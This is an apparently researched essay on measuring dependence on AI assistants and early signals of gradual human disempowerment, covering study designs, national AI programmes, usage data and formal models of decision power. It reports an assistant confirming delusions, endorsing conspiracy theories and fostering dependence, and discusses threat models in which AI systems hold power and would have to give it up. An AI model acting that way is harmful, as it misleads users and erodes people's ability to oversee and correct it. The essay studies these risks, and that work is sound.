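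Their revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows workers to December 2024. It still finds no effect on average earnings or hours, and now rules out effects larger than 2%. But the work itself was changing. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% in workplaces without such initiatives. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation.

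Employers do not choose their chatbot policies at random. Firms that encouraged chatbots were slightly younger and more productive, though such measurable differences explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. A harder problem is that employers who encourage chatbots often also provide training, which could itself change workers' pay or skills.

Pay and hours are the wrong outcomes for a study of dependence. An accountant who could no longer read a balance sheet without AI would earn the same salary as long as the AI was available. Researchers could still use the same workplaces if they tested staff without AI. About 6% of the Danish workers said their employer prohibited chatbots, and such bans can last much longer than Italy's did. However, the bans only cut use to about a third of the usual rate, and they are more common in jobs that involve sensitive data.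 Comparing people within one occupation would remove some of the difference between workers with and without bans.

### Invitations drawn by lot

Researchers can get the advantages of an employer's encouragement without its main drawback by choosing at random whom to encourage. Suppose they invite half of a sample to claim a free AI subscription. A year later, 60% of the invited people and 40% of the others use an assistant regularly. The invited group scores 0.4 points lower than the others on a test taken without AI.

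Of every 100 people in either group, 40 would use an assistant with or without an invitation, and 40 wouldn't use one in either case. The invitation changes nothing for these 80. The whole difference in scores must come from the 20 people who use AI only if somebody invites them, so

effect on those 20 = −0.4 / 0.20 = −2 points.

The researchers don't need to identify the 20 people. It also doesn't matter that users differ from non-users, because random assignment put equal shares of each kind of person in both groups.

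The calculation also assumes that the invitation causes nobody to avoid AI and that it affects scores only by changing AI use. The second assumption is easy to violate. If people must take a course on using AI carefully before they get the subscription, the course may improve their judgement. An estimate of −2 could then combine a loss of 2.5 points from using AI with a gain of 0.5 from the course. Researchers could measure the course's effect by inviting a second group to take it without getting the subscription.

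The result also applies only to people who changed their behavior because of the invitation. Ana already asks an assistant everything, so the experiment does not show what has happened to her.

Most such experiments will fail if they are small. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level, assuming that AI use lowers scores by 2 points among people whose AI use the experiment changes, on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

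| Rise in use caused by the offer | Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 36 points, as with Danish employers' encouragement | 0.72 | About 3,000 |
| 20 points | 0.40 | About 9,800 |
| 10 points, as with HomeNet's free internet | 0.20 | About 39,000 |

Halving the rise in use quadruples the number of people required. HomeNet's second panel had about 400 people, so the team was right to give up on its comparison. If researchers test everyone before the invitations go out, and those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, they need only about half as many people.

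### Malta's subscriptions and Estonia's schools

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the Maltese government announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, for everyone in Malta who completes a course on AI. According to Thian, in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*, residents aged 14 and over register with their national digital identity, take an online course of about two hours, and choose either ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft subscription.

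Take-up was quick. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reported in July that 15,839 people had finished the course within seven weeks. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, so outsiders can't check whether it provides for any research.

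Comparing people who finished with those who didn't would provide little information about AI, because finishing depends on having interest and a free evening. But the government could send a reminder or an offer of help to a random half of the roughly 18,000 people who have applied without finishing, then invite all of them to take an unaided test. A reminder would probably get far fewer than 20 in every 100 people to finish, so even 18,000 people may be too few to detect a modest effect.

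The subscriptions also expire, from about May 2027 for people who finished in the first weeks and in November 2027 for those who finished in November. Researchers could test both groups in April 2027 and again in the summer, and use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of losing the subscription. People who finished early may differ from those who finished late, but the April test would measure how much they differed beforehand. Since ChatGPT also has a free version, the study would measure the effect of losing a better assistant rather than of having none. Researchers could also count how many people start paying when the free year ends, and ask them why.

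Many young people may already use AI, so the offer may not change whether they use it. Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa*, from November 2026, reports a survey in which over 91% of Maltese students used AI every week. An offer could then raise weekly use by at most 9 percentage points, and on the assumptions in the table above, researchers would need about 48,000 students in each group. They would do better to randomise how students use AI instead of who is offered access, for example by assigning half of them an assistant that gives hints before answers.

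Malaysia may be a better place for a lottery. The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) describes an offer limited to people aged 18 to 30. *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reports that the government added another 100,000 places after a strong response. When an offer has more applicants than places, drawing the winners by lot is fair and costs almost nothing. The losers are then a good comparison group, since they wanted a subscription just as much. There would be no such group if the government kept adding places until every applicant had one.

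Estonia's national AI Leap programme brings AI, including a purpose-built learning application, into schools. Upper-secondary schools began in the 2025–26 school year and vocational schools are joining a year later, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Vocational students could therefore serve as a comparison group for one year. They differ from upper-secondary students in many ways, so the comparison is worth making only with several earlier years of test scores to check for parallel trends.

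Use also varied widely between schools in the programme. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme describes interviewing 22 students and 11 teachers at five upper-secondary schools. The participant was most surprised by the gap between schools, some of which had not even managed to create accounts. An average over all participating schools would mix real use with almost none. Comparing enthusiastic schools with reluctant ones would bring back the original problem, because enthusiastic schools probably differ in other ways too.

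AI Leap has published an independent assessment of the programme's risks by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The assessment is meant to identify possible harms early and does not measure whether they have happened. No results on what the programme's students can do without AI appear to be public yet.

### Places that get AI at different times

When a technology reaches places at different times, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't have it yet. This approach can mislead if the effect grows over time. Suppose region A gets AI assistants after year 0 and region B after year 1, assistants lower scores by 2 points for every year of use, and nothing else changes.

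| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| Region B | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Between years 0 and 1, region A falls by 2 points and region B stays the same, so comparing them gives the right answer. Between years 1 and 2, both fall by 2 points, and a researcher who uses region A as the comparison for region B will wrongly conclude that assistants had no effect on region B. Standard regression programs make this second comparison without flagging it and average it with the valid one. Researchers can avoid the error by comparing each new adopter only with places that don't yet have the technology, much as Strömberg and colleagues did with students. Once everyone has it, no valid comparison remains. This is now happening in Estonia, where vocational schools, previously a group without the programme, now have it.

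Mobile internet provides an encouraging precedent. The economists Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied the spread of 3G networks between 2008 and 2017, using Gallup surveys of more than 800,000 people in 116 countries. They compared regions within countries as coverage grew, so a scandal or recession that affected a whole country could not distort the result. This also gave them over 2,000 regions to compare. On average, approval of government fell as 3G spread, but only where the internet was uncensored.

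AI assistants will be harder to study in this way because people use them over internet connections they already have, so a company can release its product across an entire continent in an afternoon. The remaining differences in timing come mostly from regulation, age limits, school programmes and how well assistants handle a language. Researchers have to record the dates of these changes as they happen.

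### Effects on people who don't use AI

All these comparisons assume that AI does not affect the comparison group. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new work for 5% of workers who had never used one, and for 10 to 15% of such teachers. A student without an assistant may copy from a friend who has one, or get easier homework because the teacher has stopped assigning essays. If the comparison group's scores also fall, the difference between the groups will understate the harm.

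To measure this, researchers can randomise twice. They first randomly assign schools to one of two groups, one in which no students are invited and one in which half are. Then they draw the invited students by lot. Suppose the average scores on an unaided test are as follows.

| Students | Average score |
|---|---|
| Schools with no invitations | 60 |
| Schools with invitations, students not invited | 59 |
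| Schools with invitations, students invited | 57 |

Comparing invited and uninvited students within the same school shows a loss of 2 points. The loss is 3 points when invited students are compared with students at schools that had no invitations, because the uninvited students at their own school also lost a point. Dividing the 2-point difference by the rise in use would also be wrong here, since the invitations affected people whose own use never changed.

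Randomising by school also requires many schools. Students in one school share teachers and homework, so 100 students from a single school give much less information than one student from each of 100 schools. If the scores of two students at the same school have a correlation of only 0.1, testing 100 students per school requires 1 + 99 × 0.1, or almost 11, times as many students as randomising them individually. Testing 20 students in each of five times as many schools would reduce that multiple to about 3. Estonia may not have enough schools for this, which is a good reason to run the same trial in several countries at once.

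## Records of actual use

Many of the studies above depend on people's accounts of how they use AI. Strömberg and colleagues' students, for example, had to remember the month they started. AI companies have much fuller records. When Ana asks an assistant about a blood test, the company can store her question, any objection she makes to the answer, and whether she asks what the result means or only what to do. She would answer yes to the survey question "Do you use AI for health?" whichever of these she did.

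Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, as one measure for records of actual use. If a user pastes in her own draft of a letter, researchers can compare it with the final version. They can also check whether the assistant's first suggestion still shapes her requests ten turns later.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company let three outside groups study conversations with its assistant, Claude. A Stanford University group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude a task that affects others or is hard to undo. But the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. Someone can therefore give Claude important tasks many times a day and still make the decisions.

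### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of what they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to have an optional operation. An assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the operation carries no risk, by persuading her that a good mother would put it off, or by writing a message that cancels it when she wanted to go ahead.

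This definition of disempowerment applies to one person in one situation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a more lasting, society-wide loss of influence. It also excludes most skill loss. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense, so the study provides little evidence about how people lose skills.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

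| Potential for | What counts as severe | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

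The signs in the last column could appear in moderate cases as well as severe ones. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rates also depend on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of Claude's use, so an assistant with fewer programmers among its users might well have a higher overall rate.

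The researchers separately rated "reliance and dependency", meaning needing the assistant in order to function in daily life. This is closer to problematic use than to acting on an AI's output. In the severe cases, some users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, users had no working support from other people. It's impossible to tell from single conversations whether this isolation was a cause or a result of their dependence on AI.

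### How reliable the ratings are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, including the three in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The agreement is reasonable, but the check is weak for rare events. Claude rated about 1,100 of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of them, about half of the 1,100 would be mistakes, and 50 conversations are far too few to rule this out.

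The small model causes errors in the other direction. In a test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They studied one company's assistant, whose users and behaviour differ from those of other assistants, and could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They think their counts of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but only if false alarms are rare, and the researchers had only a handful of real cases with which to check their ratings of such cases.

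### A rising trend, and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky topics became more common, but that does not explain the whole rise, because the rates within those topics rose too.

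New Claude models came out around the time of the sharp rise, though the increase continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 45 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints about them, 5 of the remaining 55 conversations are risky, so the rate rises from 5% to 9% even though the number of risky conversations hasn't changed.

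People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately.

The researchers also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to help train assistants. They created 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so training with such a model probably won't solve the problem by itself.

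### What the country figures count

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents the company's first country-by-country data on ChatGPT. It covers accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and ranks 144 countries by messages per capita. At work, people are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. In *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) have released the data for outsiders to download and reuse.

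Because OpenAI counts messages, ten people who each send ten messages look the same as one person who sends 100. Ranks can mislead too, since a country's use may grow while its rank falls. In France and Czechia, the share of ChatGPT messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Older people may have used ChatGPT more, or younger people may have moved to another assistant or to an account run by their employer.

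Anthropic publishes a usage index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country's score can fall even while its people use Claude more, if use grows faster elsewhere.

Gillespie and colleagues' survey found almost the opposite, with India and Nigeria sharing the highest rate of intentional AI use, at 92%. Both results can be true because the survey counted people who used any AI at least every few months, and most of its Indian respondents were graduates, while Anthropic compares the use of one product with the whole working-age population. India's large population also puts it among the five countries with the most total Claude use (Anthropic, 2026). None of these figures shows which country depends on AI most.

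How often people use AI for something also doesn't show how much it matters to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that scientists use Claude mainly for data analysis, but that surveyed scientists considered developing ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

### How badly people estimate their own use

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with automatic logs. Most were about phones or social media. Across 66 comparisons covering 52,007 people, the correlation between estimates and logs was only 0.38. The average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in just three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23.

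Scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. The scales may still be good ones, since a person can use something for only an hour a day and be unable to stop. But researchers should not treat a high score as evidence of heavy use.

If people's errors are random, real effects look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between hours of AI use and unaided performance is −0.30, and AI users estimate their hours about as badly as phone users do. A study that relies on their estimates would find a correlation of about

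−0.30 × 0.38 = −0.11.

Researchers would need about 600 people instead of 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker correlation. The estimated effect per hour shrinks even more. If each weekly hour really lowers a test score by 1 point, the estimated loss is about 0.38² = 0.14 points.

Changes in use can be harder still to measure. If people's true hours in two waves correlate at 0.7, and people make unrelated errors each time, the change they report correlates with the true change at only about 0.22.

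Non-random errors in self-reports can create an apparent effect where none exists. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which how accurately people reported their media use depended on how much they used it and on their well-being. Suppose anxious and calm people all use an assistant for five hours a week, but the anxious ones report seven hours and the calm ones four. AI use will then appear to be correlated with anxiety, and a larger sample will make this false result look more certain.

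Logs contain errors too. Some tracking programs count an app running in the background as active use, and people may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Parry and colleagues still consider logs the better measure of how much people use something.

### What a company cannot see

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT 100 questions a month and then moves half of them to Claude. OpenAI's records would show her use falling by half, and Anthropic's would show a new user, even though she still asks 100 questions a month in total.

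An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Ana and her daughter may share one account, while Marko has one at home and another at work. OpenAI's country data leave out accounts that organisations manage, and Anthropic's pilot left them out too. If Marko's employer buys a subscription for its staff, their use may seem to fall in these data just as they start using AI more.

The people who keep using an assistant may also differ from those who stop. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, from The Decoder, reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results. This may be because they learned to use it well, or because people who got poor results stopped using it.

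Differences in a classifier's accuracy across languages can distort comparisons between countries. Sharma and colleagues checked their ratings only in English, while Search Engine Journal writes of a "non-English majority" in ChatGPT use. If a classifier caught 80% of severe cases in English but only 40% in Vietnamese, two countries with the same true rate would appear to differ by a factor of two. Researchers should have native speakers check the ratings in every language. They should also apply the same version of the classifier to every year's conversations, because a better version would find more cases even if the true rate had not changed.

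New features can also change each topic's share of messages. After OpenAI released an image generator in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. If Ana used to send 100 messages, ten of them about her health, and now sends 25 image requests as well, the health share falls from 10% to 8% even though she asks about her health as often as before.

Company records also miss what people do after a conversation. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home or office visits. One American, whom they call Rhonda, had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she told it, "I just cannot do this with you right now." She told the interviewers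 that she would keep using it, because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A researcher who had only the transcript might conclude that she had lost faith in chatbots.

Another participant, Travis, described resisting the urge to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Researchers studying skill atrophy would want to know this, but a decision not to use AI leaves no record.

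Researchers could ask people a few days after a conversation whether they followed the assistant's advice, checked it elsewhere or ignored it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest waiting days or weeks to judge the outcome of personal advice, since its consequences take time to appear.

### Data donation and linked records

In *data donation*, people download a copy of their own records and give it to researchers. Ana could download her conversation history from each assistant she uses. A program on her computer would count her health questions and the times she challenged an answer, show her the results, and send them to researchers only if she agreed. If she repeated this every year, researchers could follow her use of several products over time and compare the results with her survey answers and unaided test scores.

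In *consented linking*, panel members give a company permission to supply the records instead. An independent organisation can use a code to match the records to survey answers, so that the company doesn't see the answers and the researchers don't see names. This is less work for participants, but each company has to cooperate. Anthropic already tells people it interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. It says it may also analyse a person's answers to several studies together to see how their views change.

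People who agree to share their records probably differ from those who refuse. For example, someone who has told an assistant about an affair has a good reason to refuse. In a panel, researchers have the survey answers and test scores of those who refuse and can use them to weight the sample, but weighting won't correct for refusals caused by something that appears only in the conversations. Researchers could let people choose whether to share counts, topics or full text, since some who would never share the text might agree to share counts.

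The shared records can also improve estimates for everyone else. If people who report five hours of use a week average three hours in the logs, researchers can treat other reports of five hours as about three. This works only if the people who refuse to share their records make the same errors as those who agree.

Conversations also contain private information about other people. When Ana asks about her son's asthma, she shares part of his medical history, and he hasn't agreed to be in the study. This is a strong reason to process text on the participant's own device and delete what the study doesn't need.

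In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers received only summaries of groups of conversations, and the company withheld groups below a minimum size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these summaries and failed. But each study had its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would reconsider one of its assumptions about the risk if it supported studies over time. A person is much easier to identify from years of records than from a single conversation in a large group, so a study that follows the same people would need stronger privacy protection and a new test of whether users can be identified.

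### When the company holds the data

A company that sells an assistant has an interest in how people interpret its use. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* treats the gap between typical and heavy users as unused potential that more people could benefit from. A researcher studying dependence might instead worry about the heavy users.

Companies sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their products. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote their study, which describes Claude endorsing delusions. In the pilot, outside researchers were also free to publish inconvenient results. But Anthropic chose research groups it already knew, reviewed their data before release and had the final say over what to share. In each study, it altered or removed less than 5% of the groups of conversations it reviewed, mostly for privacy or safety. That figure excludes one Oxford question,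 whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading answers.

That decision may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check. The results of this method also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic also says that its published accuracy figures cover the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

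Researchers could use donated conversations to check a company's figures without its help. Sharma and colleagues have published the rating instructions they gave Claude, so a research team could use the same instructions on conversations from several assistants and, with the donors' permission, have people read a random sample.

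## Which early signals bear on gradual disempowerment

If company records showed that people in one country were sending an assistant twice as many messages as two years ago, we couldn't tell from that alone whether they were losing influence over their employers, their government or their culture. To choose measurements that would give early warning, we need to know how people could lose that influence and where an individual's reliance on AI contributes to the loss.

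### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues' argument runs roughly like this.

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Customs and beliefs survive only if people take them up, and a custom that ruined everyone who followed it would not last long.
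2. AI becomes able to do more of this work at lower cost. Organisations that keep using people fall behind their competitors, so even managers who would rather employ people come under pressure to replace them.
3. People lose bargaining power. A strike achieves little in a company that can run without its staff, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about angry taxpayers.
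4. A loss in one area leads to losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers can lobby for weaker labour laws, and AI-made news may persuade voters that the new laws are sensible.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the change, although they may still vote and own property.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority, which people could keep, from effective influence, which they could lose. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. In an interview with Wilbin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud compares the future owners of an AI economy to kings who owned everything on paper and ended up as figureheads. He adds that this outcome is far from certain.

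Such a loss would be hard to notice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it can lose control as many small, often rational delegations add up. For example, a hospital that lets AI schedule operations has no reason to ask how many other decisions AI took over that year.

### Where reliance on AI comes in

A warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot still loses bargaining power when his employer can replace him with a machine. Even a perfect study of reliance would therefore miss much of the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

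Reliance on AI assistants matters more where people keep their jobs than where AI replaces them. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Suppose a newspaper's journalists let an assistant choose the angle of every story, and the paper outsells its rivals because it publishes faster. Journalists' judgement then shapes less of the news people read, even though the paper hasn't dismissed anyone. Researchers could detect this shift early by measuring how often the journalists overrule the assistant.

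*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, reliance on assistants for advice and opinions would be among the earliest signals. The paper supports its argument with the effects of social media algorithms on politics, which are weak evidence about assistants. Kulveit and colleagues describe economy, culture and state as reinforcing one another, so disempowerment could equally well start with jobs.

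Reliance on AI that makes sense for each person could still harm people collectively. MIT describes an economic model in which people who study a problem for themselves also add to what their community knows. When AI gives them accurate personal answers, they study less and the shared knowledge shrinks. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the harm outweighs the benefit, and knowledge has a tipping point. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations, but they suggest also tracking how much people still contribute to public sources such as open forums and textbooks.

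Finally, people need skills to take decisions back. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might fail. The AI systems in charge would have to give up power, people might no longer have the expertise, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Tests of what people can do without AI bear only on the lack of expertise.

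### Why heavy use is a poor warning

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, argues that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone had AI write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased that AI was doing so much valuable work. Boudreaux feels that AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations. A record of his hours using AI might look the same as that of someone who asks an assistant's permission for everything.

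The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI in a particular job and whether they feel disempowered. It also suggests finding out whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while someone who prompts an image generator is more like a curator choosing among its pictures. Researchers could measure this kind of empowerment by having people describe what they want before they start, then asking others how closely the result matches the description.

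The most useful suggestion is to send human reviewers some examples they ought to flag. If a benefits officer approves an obviously wrong refusal, her signature offers applicants little protection. A commenter on the post likes the idea but warns that it will mostly reveal failures that are easy to define and anticipate. An officer may notice an error but keep quiet for fear of liability, or she may report it and wait months for her office to respond. Researchers could catch some of these failures by planting errors in fictional applicants' cases and recording whether the office corrected each decision and how long it took.

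*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also compares several formal measures of power, which show how easily researchers could measure the wrong thing. One, called POWER, measures how well someone could do on average across many possible goals. It gives a high score to a person who receives good things whatever she does, even though she controls nothing. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It separates control from luck, but a person can score highly without being able to get what she wants, for example because she doesn't know what her actions will do.

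A survey that only asked people how well off they are could make the same mistake as POWER. People might say they are well off under a government that pays everyone a generous allowance out of taxes on AI but ignores all their complaints. Asking about the last official decision they tried to change, and whether they succeeded, would be better.

### Counting who has to agree

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

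Suppose a panel of five decides by majority which medical treatments a health service will pay for. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The health service then replaces the members one at a time with AI systems that each have a vote.

| AI systems on the panel | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
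| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI systems on the panel, the three remaining people can still decide without them, but only if all three agree. If a third AI system replaces one of those people, the AI systems can decide without any person's consent. The size of a minimal coalition is three in both cases, so a health ministry that tracked only size would miss the change.

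Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, an organisation removes people from decisions. The third pathway, agenda control, is harder to detect. A panel made up entirely of people can look safe in the table even if an AI system chooses which three of 20 treatments it discusses. Boudreaux notes that the members wouldn't know about the options they never saw. To check for this, the health service could sometimes ask people to draw up their own shortlist, and count how often the panel prefers a treatment that the AI had left out.

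The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could presumably consist of a few people instead of AI systems, so researchers have to record who or what belongs to it, not only that it exists. Moon and Boudreaux advise governments and organisations to track the human share of decisive coalitions over time. They also recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in fields such as defence and critical infrastructure, and checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making if they had to.

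Boudreaux suggests some simpler warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. But the override rate can fall either because the AI system improves or because reviewers become less careful. Suppose a system makes errors in 10 of every 100 cases and reviewers catch eight of them, so they override 8% of its recommendations. If a better system makes only two errors per 100 cases and reviewers still catch 80% of them, the override rate falls to 1.6%. It would also fall to 1.6% if the system still made ten errors and reviewers caught only 16% of them. Researchers could tell which had happened by planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch.

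### What makes a signal useful

A useful signal should differ between countries where AI gives people more control over their lives and countries where it gives them less. It should change early enough for people to respond, and researchers should be able to measure it the same way in Brazil and Finland. Someone should also be able to say in advance what they would do if it got worse. For example, a benefits office could commit to halving its reviewers' caseload if they catch fewer than 70% of planted errors.

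The table applies these tests to nine possible signals. The ratings are judgements, and for the signals with little data they are necessarily rough.

| Signal | Separates empowering from disempowering use? | Moves early? | Comparable across countries? | A decision it could change | Data now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | No | Yes | With logs | Hardly any | Plenty |
| Stated trust | No | Unclear | If the scale passes invariance tests | Hardly any | Many surveys, few repeated |
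| Self-rated dependence | Partly | Perhaps | Not yet shown | Help for people who can't control their use | Small panels |
| Unaided performance | Partly | For some skills | With equally hard tests | When students may use AI | A few studies, each in one country |
| Error-catching | Mostly | Yes | With the same planted errors | How many cases a reviewer handles | Mostly short experiments |
| Time to recover when AI is withdrawn | Mostly | Partly | For the same task | Backup staff and regular practice | Almost none |
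| Willingness to let AI decide | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | Which roles the law reserves for people | 35 countries, one wave in 2023 |
| Survival of non-AI alternatives | Mostly | Yes | By trying to use them | Whether to keep a human service open | No comparable series |
| Share of consequential decisions made without human review | Partly | Yes | With an agreed list of decisions | Where the law requires a person | No accepted measure |

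Researchers have the most data on hours of use and trust, which bear least on disempowerment. Self-ratings are not much more informative, since in the American panels self-rated dependence seemed to rise while people became less willing to delegate. Unaided performance bears only partly on disempowerment because some lost skills, such as navigating by the stars, hardly matter.

People's willingness to let AI make decisions could change before institutions do, but their consent may have little effect on whether institutions use AI. Banks, for example, don't usually ask customers whether AI may assess their loans. A rise in the share of decisions made by AI is a worse sign if willingness stays low than if it rises too, because institutions are doing something people have said they don't want.

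Researchers can measure whether alternatives to AI survive by trying to use them. In every country, they could attempt the same 20 tasks without AI, such as speaking to a nurse or appealing against a refused benefit. If they complete 18 in one country in the first wave and 11 three years later, people there have come to need AI more, as Ana did when the only clinic in town closed. A government that saw this number fall could still keep the remaining services open, which is much easier than rebuilding them.

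Recovery time can give an early warning only if someone tests it by switching the AI off before an emergency. An office could work without AI for a few days each year and record how long its staff take to return to their normal speed and accuracy. If that time grows from one day to four, the office is losing its ability to work without AI, even though its everyday performance may have improved.

To estimate the share of decisions made without human review, researchers first have to agree on which decisions count, such as refusing a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment. They could then trace a random sample of these decisions and identify who could have stopped each one. They should also record how long each review took. An officer who approves 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours has an average of 90 seconds for each, so probably not all 300 should count as human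 decisions.

Some signals are more informative in combination. Heavy use of AI is probably not a cause for concern if people still catch its errors and can easily do without it. But if people get worse at catching errors as alternatives disappear, they are losing both the ability to notice a bad decision and the option of using something other than AI.

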